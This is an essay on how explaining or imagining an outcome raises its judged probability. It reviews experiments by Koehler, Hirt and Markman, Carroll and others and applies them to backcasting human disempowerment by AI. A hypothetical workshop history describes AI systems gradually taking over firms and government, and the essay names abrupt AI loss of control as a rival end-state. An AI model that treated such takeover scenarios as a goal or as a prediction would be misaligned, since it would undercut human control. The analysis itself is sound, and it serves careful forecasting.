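# How explaining, imagining or assuming an outcome changes its judged probability, and what this means for reasoning back from human disempowerment

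## What it means to reason backward from an assumed outcome

Reasoning backward from an assumed outcome means fixing a future state first and then asking how the world could have reached it. Energy and transport planners do this to test whether a target is attainable, project teams do it to find weaknesses in a plan, and some writers on artificial intelligence do it to work out how humans might lose control of their societies. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who explain or imagine an outcome, or who hear that it happened, tend to rate it as more probable than they otherwise would. Working out how an outcome could happen may therefore also change how likely it seems, even if no one has learned anything new about the odds.

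A workshop organiser might tell ten people that the year is 2050, that AI systems steer the economy and the government, and that humans no longer have much say in either. The group has two hours to write the history of how this came about. Their history might begin with companies letting AI systems choose suppliers and staff, because the firms that did so undercut the firms that did not. Ministries followed, since they could no longer keep up with the companies they regulated. By the late 2030s governments drew most of their revenue from AI-run firms and little from wages, and they paid less attention to voters. Around 2045 a parliament tried to undo these changes and found that nobody in the civil service could run the tax system any more.

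The two-hour exercise can still be useful. If the group gets stuck on a step that nobody can make sense of, such as why the courts went along with it, that is a reason to doubt that particular route. If it writes three quite different histories that all pass through the same step, that step would be a good place to intervene. But the group cannot learn the probability of the ending from its history, because the organiser supplied the ending before anyone started writing. A second group, told that in 2050 humans are still firmly in charge of very capable AI, would also write a history, quite possibly one that reads just as well.

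### Forecasting, backcasting and the premortem

Forecasting starts from the present and estimates what will happen, while backcasting fixes a future end-state and works back to the steps that could lead to it. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) sort studies of the future by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone could reach a specific target. They put backcasting entirely in the last group and see no overlap between it and prediction. They argue that prediction needs a fairly stable system, whereas people use backcasting when they want the system to change.

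The method comes from energy policy after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Most official proposals in the United States at the time assumed that energy consumption would grow and focused on how to supply it. In a 1976 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the physicist Amory Lovins described an alternative path and argued that the country had to choose soon, because commitments to the official path could foreclose the alternative. Lovins called his procedure backward-looking analysis. The Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the term "backcasting" in 1982 and credited Lovins with the method, according to *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), a study of energy planning in Denmark. Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982) proposed that analysts set policy goals and then determine how a country could meet them. His *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed the method for environment and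 development problems over spans of 20 to 100 years.

Robinson wrote in 1990 that backcasting is concerned with how people can attain desirable futures, "not with what futures are likely to happen". He wanted to know whether a chosen future was physically feasible and which policies it would require. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, reason that over long periods people can deliberately bring about a future that was not the most likely one on past trends, so a study of likely futures would miss it. They add that some backcasters work from the end to the present, while others write forward from the present with the end already in mind. Both procedures fix the ending, and the psychologists are concerned more with that than with the direction of the writing.

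In the Danish study, Damsø and his co-authors asked whether the Region of Zealand, with its 17 municipalities, could run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. They projected that without intervention the region's energy demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, more than the 129 petajoules they estimated its renewable resources could supply. But they also estimated that savings and efficiency measures could bring demand in 2050 down to 75 petajoules, which those resources could meet. The backcast therefore shows that the target is feasible if the region makes most of those savings. It doesn't show how likely this is. Damsø and his co-authors point out that the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so the outcome would depend on whether municipalities, utilities and state agencies carried out the plan.

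An outcome can be feasible without being likely. *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making* (Geurs and van Wee, 2004) describes a Dutch project that assumed an 80% cut in transport's carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2030. Emissions had risen by about 30% in the first ten of those years. The project still found a way to reach the target, but it had to assume much faster technical development, stringent changes in behaviour and changes in economic structures across countries. It also found that measures for 2030 had to start almost at once, because a country needs at least 15 to 30 years to renew its whole stock of vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft. An analyst who only extrapolated the trend would have had no reason to work out that deadline.

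All these planners chose an end-state they wanted, but the procedure doesn't require this. Kishita and colleagues allow for an undesirable endpoint in their definition, and Kok (2011) notes that the futures in backcasting studies are mostly either optimistic, or disagreeable and pessimistic. When the ending is bad, the group uses the result to look for steps to block.

In a premortem, a closely related exercise, a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein described it for managers in 2007, and Collins sets out Klein's procedure in *The premortem*. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member independently writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally withhold out of politeness. The members then take turns reading out one reason until all are listed,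 and the project manager uses the list to repair the plan. Writers on the technique call this kind of thinking prospective hindsight, which means treating a future event as if it had already happened in order to explain it. Collins considers the academic literature on premortems thin.

### Who explains, who imagines and who hears the outcome

The workshop group explains an outcome, probably pictures it, and listens to an organiser who speaks as though it were a fact. Psychologists have mostly studied these activities one at a time, and their names for the resulting effects overlap, so it helps to specify who does what.

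The *explanation effect* is the rise in an outcome's judged probability after a person explains, often in writing, how it could come about. The psychologist Edward Hirt calls this explanation bias and also applies the term to imagining an outcome.

The *imagination effect* is the rise in the probability a person assigns to a future outcome after imagining it. The person only has to picture the outcome, such as a morning in 2050 when no human minister makes a decision, without having to explain its causes.

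In memory research, *imagination inflation* means that people become more confident that a past event happened after they imagine it. A person imagines an event from their own past, such as a childhood accident, and then rates how sure they are that it took place. Some writers also use the term for the imagination effect.

In *hindsight bias*, knowing an outcome distorts what people think they knew or expected beforehand. For example, after learning who won an election, someone might remember being more confident of that result than they were.

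*Creeping determinism* is the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's name for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. In experiments, people who are told how a historical episode ended judge that the circumstances had made this ending likely all along.

Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of the experiments on explaining and imagining, proposes that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it can account for the evidence. On this account, any task that requires this temporary assumption should be enough to raise confidence in the possibility, at the expense of others that deserved attention. This is a theory about the cause of the effects, but if it is right, it applies to a backcast, which requires people to suppose the outcome. Knowing that nobody has been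 to 2050, and that they are only supposing, may therefore not protect members of the workshop group.

The *focal outcome* is the one outcome that a question or task focuses on, here the loss of human influence. In *backward activation*, a stated outcome draws attention to the features of the starting conditions that fit it. Once the group has heard the ending, it may think readily of companies that already hand decisions to software and hardly at all of courts, unions, or voters who have thrown out governments before. The group could use those neglected features to construct an *alternative branch*, a course of events that starts from the same present and ends in a different state.

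### Four states of the world in 2050

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, or DPMC, advises officials to identify the range of potential futures in a separate exercise before they backcast from any one of them. Its worry is that a desired future may otherwise turn out to be today's world carried forward. The same order of work has another use here, because a group can only compare the probability of an ending with that of its rivals if it has named the rivals. Four end-states will serve as the running example:

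1. Gradual human disempowerment. Over years or decades, and without any single decisive event, humans lose effective influence over the course of society to AI systems. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* describes such a course.
2. Abrupt loss of control to AI. AI systems take that influence within a short period, against human opposition or before humans can organise any.
3. Humans keep control of widely used AI. AI systems do much of the work in companies and governments, and people can still overrule, replace or withdraw them.
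4. AI remains limited in its role. For technical, economic or political reasons, AI systems never take over much of the running of society, or people pull them back out of it.

The first two are both forms of human disempowerment, and the organiser's opening announcement fits either. The four don't overlap, provided a world with a slow erosion and then a sudden seizure counts under whichever phase took away most of humans' influence. For simplicity, the example also treats them as the only possibilities, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

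### Why "how would we get there?" differs from "how likely is it?"

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Swapping the two can change it greatly. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play basketball professionally. In the workshop, the group assumes the ending and looks for steps that would probably have come before it. A forecaster has to start from steps that may happen and account for the endings that may follow, including endings the group did not assume.

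An example with invented numbers shows the difference. It uses 100 possible futures and one step from the group's history, in which most large companies let AI systems make their everyday management decisions by 2035.

| State in 2050 | Futures out of 100 | Of these, futures that include the step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual human disempowerment | 10 | 9 |
| Abrupt loss of control to AI | 5 | 3 |
| Humans keep control of widely used AI | 50 | 45 |
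| AI remains limited in its role | 35 | 3 |
| All states | 100 | 60 |

Of the 60 futures that include the step, 9 (15%) end in gradual disempowerment and 45 (75%) end with humans in control. The group is looking at the first row, where 9 of the 10 futures that end in gradual disempowerment include the step, so the step looks like it leads to that ending. But it is just as common in the futures where humans keep control (45 of 50), so it is not evidence for either of these two endings over the other.

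The standard measure of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For this step, the ratio is 1 when gradual disempowerment is compared with continued human control. It is about 1.6 when gradual disempowerment is compared with all three rival states together, because only 51 of the other 90 futures (57%) include the step. That ratio raises the probability of gradual disempowerment from 10% before anyone knows about the step to 15% once it is known to have happened. Writing the step into a history does not raise the probability, because a sentence in a workshop document is not evidence that companies have taken the step.

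A long history can also be improbable even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose the group's history has five steps, each with a 70% chance of following once the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has a probability of about 17%. The ending may be more probable than that, because other sequences can also lead to it. To estimate its probability, the group would have to add up all the routes that lead there and weigh them against the routes that lead elsewhere, which it can't do from a single history, however detailed.

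Such an exercise can nevertheless change the real probability of its ending by changing what people do afterwards. *Backcasting* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that a future people want becomes more likely if enough of them work towards it. An unwanted ending should likewise become less likely if people work to prevent it. If the workshop's history persuades a government to keep enough trained staff to run its tax system without AI, the loss of human control becomes a little less likely, even if all the participants now think it more likely.

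## The explanation effect

In 1977 the psychologists Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain an event that might have happened later in a patient's life, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme. The participants knew that these events were hypothetical, but those who had explained an event still rated it as more likely than people who had not. Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) describes this as the first demonstration of the effect.

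The experimenters chose the event, so being asked to explain it gave participants no evidence about what the patient would do. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports that participants in Anderson and Sechler's 1986 experiments gave higher estimates after explaining an event than they had before. This counts against the possibility that the people who explained an event were already more inclined to believe in it.

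The explanation effect also occurs when people explain their own future. In a 1981 experiment that Hirt and Markman describe, participants who explained how they might succeed at an upcoming anagram task then thought success more likely. Hirt and Markman also list this experiment among those in which explaining changed later behaviour, so the exercise may have changed participants' actual chance of success as well as their estimate of it. Explaining can't change the outcome of a stranger's case history, or of a football game that participants only watch.

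### Explaining who won a game

Sherman, Zehner, Johnson and Hirt used the task with football in 1983. Markman and Hirt ran a later version, reported in *Social Prediction and the “Allegiance Bias”* (2002), with 150 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Some were Notre Dame fans, some were Miami fans and some were neutral. A couple of weeks before Notre Dame and Miami were due to play, everyone spent 15 minutes reading the teams' records, rankings and statistics. Some students then explained a Notre Dame win, some explained a Miami win, and the rest explained nothing.

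The instructions for explaining were similar to what the organiser of the 2050 workshop says. Students had to imagine that the game was over and the named team had won, and to "think about it as though it already took place". They wrote down any evidence that might explain the win or might have let someone predict it. The experimenters then reminded them that nobody knew the result and asked what they thought would really happen.

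Students who had explained nothing expected Notre Dame to win by 2.5 points on average. Those who had explained a Notre Dame win expected a margin of 5.8 points, and those who had explained a Miami win expected Miami to win by 3.25, though both groups had the same packet of statistics. On a scale from 1 (Miami will very probably win) to 13 (Notre Dame will very probably win), the average ratings were 9.3 after explaining a Notre Dame win, 7.5 after explaining nothing and 6.1 after explaining a Miami win.

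Each of the nine groups had only about 17 students. The shift in the predicted margin towards Miami was clearly significant at the usual statistical threshold, but the shift towards Notre Dame was not (p = 0.09). The 13-point scale doesn't convert into percentages, so the results don't show how many percentage points an explanation adds to a probability. Markman and Hirt also told the students to expect a memory test, because earlier experiments had found a particularly strong effect with that instruction. Their results are therefore probably near the upper end of the range of effect sizes.

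Students who had explained a win made a different forecast from the others, but the groups did not differ in how confident they said they were in their predictions. A person who has just explained an outcome may therefore have no sense that their judgement has changed.

### Theories that outlasted their evidence

In the experiments described so far, people explained something they knew was hypothetical. Anderson, Lepper and Ross studied what happens when people explain something they believe and then learn that the evidence for it was invented (*Perseverance of Social Theories*, 1980).

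Their first experiment had 70 Stanford undergraduates. Most of them read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky choice and a cautious one. Half of these students saw a successful firefighter who took the risks, and the other half saw one who was cautious. The students then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two thirds of these students next read a detailed notice saying that the experimenters had made up the information, had assigned the versions by chance, and did not know the true relationship. A control group saw no relationship and wrote no explanation.

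All the students then estimated how often successful and failed firefighters choose the risky option. The control group guessed that successful ones choose it 25.5 percentage points more often. Students who had explained why risk-takers succeed put the difference at 36.0 points, even after learning that the cases were fictitious. Those who had explained the reverse put it at −1.3 points.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the students' theories had survived "virtually intact", which seems a little strong. The two versions of the story produced estimates 66 points apart among students who never read the notice, and 37 points apart among those who did. The notice therefore seems to have had some effect on this measure, even though the overall weakening of belief was not statistically significant in a sample of this size. But 37 points is still a large difference for two invented cases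 to leave.

Every student with a theory in that experiment had also explained it, so we can't tell from the result how much the explaining contributed. The second experiment separated having a theory from explaining it, using six groups of ten students. The table gives the average estimate of how much more often successful firefighters choose the risky option, in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the two versions, calculated from the other two columns.

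| What the students did | Cases favoured risk-taking | Cases favoured caution | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote no explanation and never learned that the cases were invented | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned that the cases were invented | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Wrote no explanation, then learned that the cases were invented | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

The belief survived even without a written explanation, since the students in the bottom row wrote nothing and still kept about half of the distance. But students who had written an explanation held on to their theory significantly more, on a score that combined three measures of belief. Of the three, the estimates in the table show this effect most weakly. In those estimates, the extra persistence appears only among students whose cases favoured caution, and taken alone it isn't statistically significant. The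 effect is clearer in the students' predictions of how firefighters would answer five new dilemmas, where the distance was 67.6 points with a written explanation and 36.0 without.

Anderson and colleagues point out that people often work out causes without being asked. If some students in the bottom row privately thought of a reason why cautious firefighters do well, the experiment understates the effect of explaining.

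The students do not seem to have disbelieved the notice. In interviews afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately and none voiced any suspicion of it. They felt that it had little to do with the question, because the relationship they had explained seemed correct anyway. One student who had explained the success of risk-takers worried on the experimenters' behalf that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although other students in the same study had just become convinced that it was.

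In the first experiment, some students explained the relationship with a general cause, for example that a firefighter has to accept danger to save people from a burning building. Others only restated that the better firefighter had picked the riskier answers. Beliefs survived better among students who had given a general cause. In the second experiment, where half as many students wrote explanations, the correlation pointed the same way but was not significant. This pattern makes sense if the general cause sustains the belief, because a reason why risk-takers succeed still applies after the two men turn out to be fictitious, unlike a summary of their answers. But it is only a correlation, and students who already found the relationship plausible may have found it easier to think of a general cause.

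According to Hirt and Markman, Anderson found in 1983 that people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

### Two accounts of the cause

Most researchers explain the effect by availability. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples of it come to mind. This often works, since common things are usually easier to recall, but it misleads when examples are easy to recall for another reason, such as having just written a page of them. A student who has explained a Miami win has Miami's strengths fresh in memory when asked about the real game, and relies on them without correcting for why they came to mind. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, apply the idea to beliefs like those about firefighters, and suggest that such a belief may depend on the relative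 availability of causal arguments.

The explanation effect may not require causal arguments. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, argued that an event could seem more likely just because it had become easier to imagine.

Koehler's account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* starts earlier, with the temporary assumption that the outcome is true. In his view, this assumption changes how the person represents the problem, so that "who will win?" becomes something like "how did Miami win?". It also changes how they weigh evidence, so that a narrow defeat by a strong opponent, which could count for or against Miami, now looks like a sign of quality. Finally, it leads them to look mostly for things that a winning team would have.

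The two accounts overlap a good deal. As Hirt and Markman note, both imply that information favouring the explained outcome will be easier to reach when the person makes a judgement. Finding such information in people's memories therefore doesn't decide between them. They come apart in other situations:

- If someone reads a memorable list of reasons for a Miami win without ever supposing that Miami won, the availability account implies that a Miami win will seem likelier. Koehler's account doesn't need this to happen.
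- If someone supposes that Miami won but has no occasion to think of reasons, Koehler's account implies a rise. The availability account implies little or none, unless supposing the win also makes it easier to picture.
- If an ambiguous new fact arrives after the supposing, Koehler's account implies that the person will read it in Miami's favour. The availability account is about what people retrieve and has no particular implication for how they read new facts.

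The football experiments contain some evidence on memory. Students in Markman and Hirt's experiment listed every fact they could remember about the teams, either just before or after making their predictions. Of the remembered facts that favoured one side, 50% favoured Notre Dame when students had explained a Notre Dame win, compared with 44% when they had explained a Miami win. Students who remembered more facts in favour of a team also tended to rate that team's chances higher, but the correlations were modest, at 0.25 and 0.28 after allowing for the other variables in the study. They account for only 6 to 8% of the remaining variation in the students' predictions. The rest could have other causes, including careless measurement of memory.

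The 1983 experiment is harder for the simple availability account to explain. Sherman and his co-authors asked some participants to form an impression of the coming game as they read, and others to memorise the facts. According to Markman and Hirt, the participants who had formed an impression later remembered more facts in favour of the team whose win they had explained, yet their predictions showed little bias. Presumably they answered from the opinion they had already formed and did not consult their memory of the facts again. An availability theorist can accept this by adding that easily recalled reasons matter only when people build their judgement from them on the spot.

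Koehler's account can also explain this result, because someone who has already decided what the statistics mean has less left to reinterpret, even while supposing that the other team won. The week-long persistence is compatible with both accounts too, since a good causal argument and a new way of reading the evidence may both stay easy to recall for a week. The finding about general causes among the firefighter students somewhat favours availability, because all of those students accepted the relationship while they wrote, and the ones who came away with a reusable argument kept more of their belief. On the whole, the experiments fit both accounts, and both processes may well operate at once.

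### Is supposing an outcome enough?

Koehler's boldest claim is that treating a hypothesis as true is enough to raise confidence in it, whatever the task. If this is right, the 2050 workshop would have this effect on its members even if nobody wrote a history. Discussing what to teach in schools in a world where humans have already lost control would be enough.

Koehler's claim goes further than the studies he reviewed. In those studies people either explained an outcome or imagined a scenario, so they both supposed the outcome and produced support for it. That leaves open whether supposing alone would have been enough. A cleaner test would have neutral students suppose that Miami had won and then plan the victory parade. They would have to treat the win as a fact but would have no reason to list its causes.

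The football fans in Markman and Hirt's experiment are a difficult case for the claim. Like the other participants, they were told to think of the named team's win as something that had already happened, but explaining a rival's win did not raise their belief in it. Miami fans who explained a Notre Dame win gave an average rating of 6.0, against 6.4 for Miami fans who explained nothing. Notre Dame fans who explained a Miami win averaged 9.1, against 8.7 for those who explained nothing. Both averages moved slightly away from the outcome the fans had explained, though neither difference was significant.

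Koehler could reply that the fans never really supposed the rival would win. Their texts offer some support for this, since fans who explained a rival's win used more phrases like "despite the fact that" and "surprisingly", and 10 out of 37 went on, unprompted, to write on the next page why the rival would not win after all. But this reply weakens the claim, because if "treating a hypothesis as true" describes what happens in someone's head, no task guarantees it, and researchers would need a way to detect it other than checking whether confidence went up. The fans are a counterexample if the phrase describes the task instead. A more defensible claim is that supposing an outcome tends to raise confidence in it among people with no settled opinion and no stake in the answer.

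### Who resists, and which explanations fail

Knowledge alone does not seem to protect people from the explanation effect. The neutral students in the 2002 experiment scored 7.9 out of 10 on a football quiz, only slightly below the Notre Dame fans' 8.6, and explaining an outcome still changed their predictions. According to Markman and Hirt, the participants who resisted the effect in Hirt and Sherman's 1985 experiment knew a lot about football, had set out to form an impression while they read, and had received information that was easy to fit with what they already knew. Knowledgeable participants without the other two conditions did not show the same resistance.

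For the workshop, this suggests that an AI researcher with no settled view about 2050 could be as open to the effect as anyone else. A researcher who had already formed an estimate from familiar kinds of evidence should be less affected. This is an extrapolation from college football, where people can read good statistics on both teams and see many similar games.

The fans resisted for a different reason, their attachment to a team, and this did not make them good forecasters. Miami and Notre Dame fans each leaned towards their own team whichever outcome they had explained, although both groups had read the same packet. Their memories also favoured their own team. Someone committed to the view that AI will bring disaster, or that it cannot, might likewise leave a workshop with their opinion unchanged, which would not be evidence for or against that opinion.

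The fans also wrote poorer explanations of the outcome they disliked. Miami fans gave an average of 3.2 arguments for a Notre Dame win and 4.1 for a Miami win, and judges who did not know which group a text came from rated the explanations of a Notre Dame win lower in quality. Neutral students wrote explanations of about equal quality for both teams. It is therefore hard to say whether the fans' judgments stayed the same because they cared about the result or because their explanations were weak. Their explanations may also have been weak because they cared.

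When an explanation is hard for everybody to write, the availability account gives a reason to expect a weaker explanation effect, and perhaps a reversed one, because people may take the difficulty as a sign that the outcome is unlikely. The best evidence for this mechanism comes from research on memory. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) asked some people to recall 4 childhood events, which is easy, and others to recall 12, which is hard. Those who recalled 12 were more likely to conclude that they could not remember large parts of their childhood, even though they had recalled three times as many events. This tendency weakened when the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on the task.

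By analogy, a group that has to find a dozen separate routes to human disempowerment might judge it less likely than a group that has to find two. This prediction may not hold, because nobody in the childhood experiment explained a future event. It is consistent with an earlier finding by Hirt and Markman that the effect of explaining an alternative depends on how plausible people find that alternative.

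An explanation can also affect people who didn't write it. Tešić and Hahn ran five experiments on people who received an explanation of a claim from someone else. The first replicated, with real-world explanations, the earlier finding that this makes people more confident in the claim. In later experiments, giving an explanation also changed how reliable the explainer seemed, which accounted for part of the increase in confidence. Explanations made more difference when they came from a source of low reliability than from a highly reliable one, perhaps because people already tend to believe a reliable source without an explanation. The workshop's history could affect its readers in the same way. A fluent account of how humans lost control might make the ending seem more likely and the writers more trustworthy, even though the organiser chose the ending before they started writing.

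## The imagination effect and imagination inflation

People who explain an outcome usually picture it too, so an experiment on explaining can't easily show whether the explaining or the picturing changed their estimates. Carroll tried to separate the two by asking some students only to imagine an outcome and others to imagine and explain it. The two groups' predictions did not differ. If this holds generally, the workshop group could skip its history, spend two hours picturing daily life in 2050, and still leave with a higher estimate.

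### Picturing a future event

Carroll ran his first experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than the others did.

In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match, but did not change their predictions of the team's win-loss record. Perhaps an invitation is easier to picture than a win-loss record, but the experiment did not test this.

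Both groups in the election study imagined an outcome, so the result shows that it mattered which outcome they imagined, but not how far either group had moved from what it would have said without imagining anything. A neutral baseline is also hard to find. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork argue in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* that merely naming a particular future outcome makes people see it as more likely, and that imagining or explaining it strengthens the bias. A comparison group that is only asked "how likely is a Ford victory?" may therefore already lean a little towards Ford.

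Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding to people's own lives in 1982. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that this could happen to them. The researchers also tested behaviour by telling some homeowners about the features of a cable television service and having others imagine using it. When asked to subscribe weeks later, 19.5% of the first group and 47.4% of the second signed up, according to Rivadulla-Duró (2025) in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, a philosophical review of such experiments.

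That is a large difference, but it is weaker evidence about probability judgements than the election study. Subscribing is a choice, and picturing pleasant evenings in front of the television may simply have made people want the service. The anagram task has the same problem, because the exercise could also affect what people went on to do.

Imagining success can also make people try less hard. Rivadulla-Duró describes a one-year weight-loss programme in which the participants with pessimistic expectations and rosy fantasies had the poorest results. So even when imagining an outcome changes what people do, it may not make that outcome more likely.

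### Remembering something that was only imagined

The memory experiments concern events that people could in principle check against their own past. Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman (1996) asked people how confident they were that various things had happened to them as children, such as breaking a window with their hand. They answered on a scale from 1 to 8, where ratings up to 4 meant the event had probably not happened. Two weeks later, the participants imagined some of eight target events and then rated their confidence again.

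Among the target events that people first rated 4 or lower, confidence rose for 34% of those they imagined and 25% of those they did not. In both groups of events, confidence most often stayed the same.

Confidence rose for a quarter of the events that nobody had imagined, and on this basis Pezdek and Eddy argued in 2001 that the finding was regression to the mean. Any rating contains some chance error, for example from haste or a slip of the pen. Ratings that were unusually low by chance tend to be higher the second time, and unusually high ones lower, even if people's beliefs have not changed. A researcher who looks only at events with low first ratings will therefore see confidence rise.

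Pezdek and Eddy repeated the experiment with some changes, using younger and older adults. Low ratings rose and high ratings fell, as they had expected. This happened for the target events, whether or not people had imagined them, and for the other events on the list. They concluded that imagination inflation was a statistical artefact.

Garry and four colleagues replied that regression to the mean should affect imagined and unimagined events alike, so it can't explain a difference between them. They found such a difference in Pezdek and Eddy's data. Ratings that started low rose by an average of 1.20 points for imagined events and 0.76 points for unimagined ones.

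The reply's logic is right, since the unimagined events are included to show how much ratings drift on their own. But the difference the reply reports in those data is weak evidence, because it comes from only four events and reached significance (p = 0.04) on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a real effect should raise high ratings as well as low ones. Pezdek and Eddy expected that it would. Garry and her colleagues saw no reason why it should, because imagining an event might affect people's belief in it differently if they doubted it than if they already believed it. They compared imagining to an antidepressant, which may lift the mood of depressed people without making everyone else happier.

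Pezdek and Eddy also expected a real effect to be stronger in older adults, who are worse at telling what they imagined from what they saw, but they found no such difference. One of the events in their study was finding a $10 bill in a parking lot at about the age of ten. Garry and her colleagues pointed out that the older participants, who were 76 on average, had been that age around 1933, when $10 was worth nearly $120 in 2001 dollars and there were few parking lots. The older group may have resisted the suggestion because it was implausible. Several later studies did find more imagination inflation in older people, which supports a real effect.

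Across the experiments on childhood events, however, imagining an event only slightly raises people's belief that it happened, and they generally still think it did not. A rise in confidence is also much less than a false memory, in which someone seems to recall the scene itself.

The dispute over regression does not affect Carroll's result, because he compared groups who had imagined different outcomes. Chance error in their predictions would not systematically favour the candidate each group had imagined winning.

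The two effects probably also arise differently. Someone who imagined breaking a window may later find the event familiar and conclude that it happened, when it is familiar because they imagined it in the laboratory. People can't mistake an imagined event in 2050 for a memory in this way. But, as Rivadulla-Duró points out, people in the probability experiments are not known to have confused the imagined event with a real one either, and their estimates still changed.

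Rivadulla-Duró proposes that associative memory, which links things that have occurred together, processes mental images much like perceptions, regardless of where they came from. When people later judge how easily an event comes to mind, the imagined occasion counts along with any real ones. This adds a possible mechanism to the availability account of the explanation effect.

An experiment by Shidlovski, Schul and Mayo in 2014 offers some support. Participants imagined an event, then sorted sentences by pressing keys. They were faster when sentences about the imagined event shared a key with true sentences than with false ones, even though they acknowledged the event had not occurred.

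### When an outcome is hard to picture

An outcome can also seem less likely when it is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with an invented illness in their 1985 study, *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (reprinted 2012).

Students read that the illness was spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read about a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Within each group, some students only read the description and others also tried to imagine having the illness.

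Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the illness. Students who tried to imagine the difficult ones rated their risk lower than students who had only read about them. The students seem to have treated the difficulty of imagining the symptoms as information about their risk, much as the people who struggled to recall 12 childhood events treated their difficulty as information about their memory.

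Difficulty imagining an outcome can be a reasonable clue that it is unlikely. When people think up alternatives to something that happened to them, the first ones they produce tend to be those they find most plausible and vivid, so an alternative may come easily because it is plausible. Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026) examine this possibility alongside the effects of difficulty and vividness themselves. In the illness experiment, though, difficulty was misleading, because most people don't know what an inflamed liver feels like, and that has no bearing on how common liver disease is.

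Gradual human disempowerment, like the inflamed liver, is hard to imagine. It has no decisive event, and much of it consists of things that stop mattering, such as elections that no longer change any policy. Someone who tries to picture it may see people walking into an ordinary office and conclude that the idea is far-fetched. Abrupt loss of control is easier to imagine because films have shown it. A group that pictured both might come to think the abrupt version more likely and the gradual one less likely, without having learned anything about either.

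The organiser's instructions can change how easy the end-state is to imagine. "Imagine a society in which humans have gradually lost influence" is a difficult request. "Describe the day in 2045 when parliament found that it could not run the tax system" is much easier, and would probably raise the estimate. The same end-state could therefore seem more or less likely depending on how concrete the organiser makes it. This extrapolates from a student's own health to the future of a whole society, but it suggests that picturing an end-state need not make it seem more likely.

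It also complicates the obvious remedy of spending equal time picturing each of the four states, because equal time would not make them equally easy to imagine. "AI remains limited in its role", for example, is mostly an absence of change and may be as hard to picture as gradual disempowerment.

### Going over the same scene again

A research team may return to one scenario many times over several months. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied such repetition on a much smaller scale. Thirty Boston University students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the experimenters combined these at random. For each combination, a student had 12.5 seconds to imagine a positive, negative or emotionally neutral encounter within the next five years. The next day the students imagined half of the 90 events four times and the other half once, and rated each event's plausibility from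 1 to 5.

De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, used nearly the same procedure with past events. Students recalled real events and imagined them turning out better, worse, or changed in a way that didn't matter emotionally. One student remembered missing a film because a friend's credit card had failed, and imagined that the card had worked. The analysis covered 30 students and included only alternatives they had not thought of before the experiment.

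The table gives the average ratings from both experiments, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Imagined event | Plausibility, imagined once | Plausibility, imagined four times | Ease, imagined once | Ease, imagined four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future, positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 4.02 |
| Future, negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.04 | 3.98 |
| Future, neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.77 |
| Past, better than what happened | 2.89 | 2.59 | 3.52 | 3.96 |
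| Past, worse than what happened | 3.02 | 2.86 | 3.68 | 4.08 |
| Past, neutral change | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.85 |

Repetition made the emotional future events seem more plausible, but the small rise for neutral future events was not significant. For past events, repetition lowered plausibility overall, and the drop did not differ reliably among the three kinds of change.

Events became easier to imagine in every row, but they didn't always become more plausible, so ease alone can't explain these results. Neutral future events became much easier to imagine but hardly more plausible, and alternatives to the past became easier to imagine but less plausible. Detail also increased in every row. Among the students who imagined emotional future events, those whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and especially emotional arousal (a correlation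 of 0.59). That doesn't show that arousal caused the rise, because there were only 30 students and arousal wasn't controlled separately.

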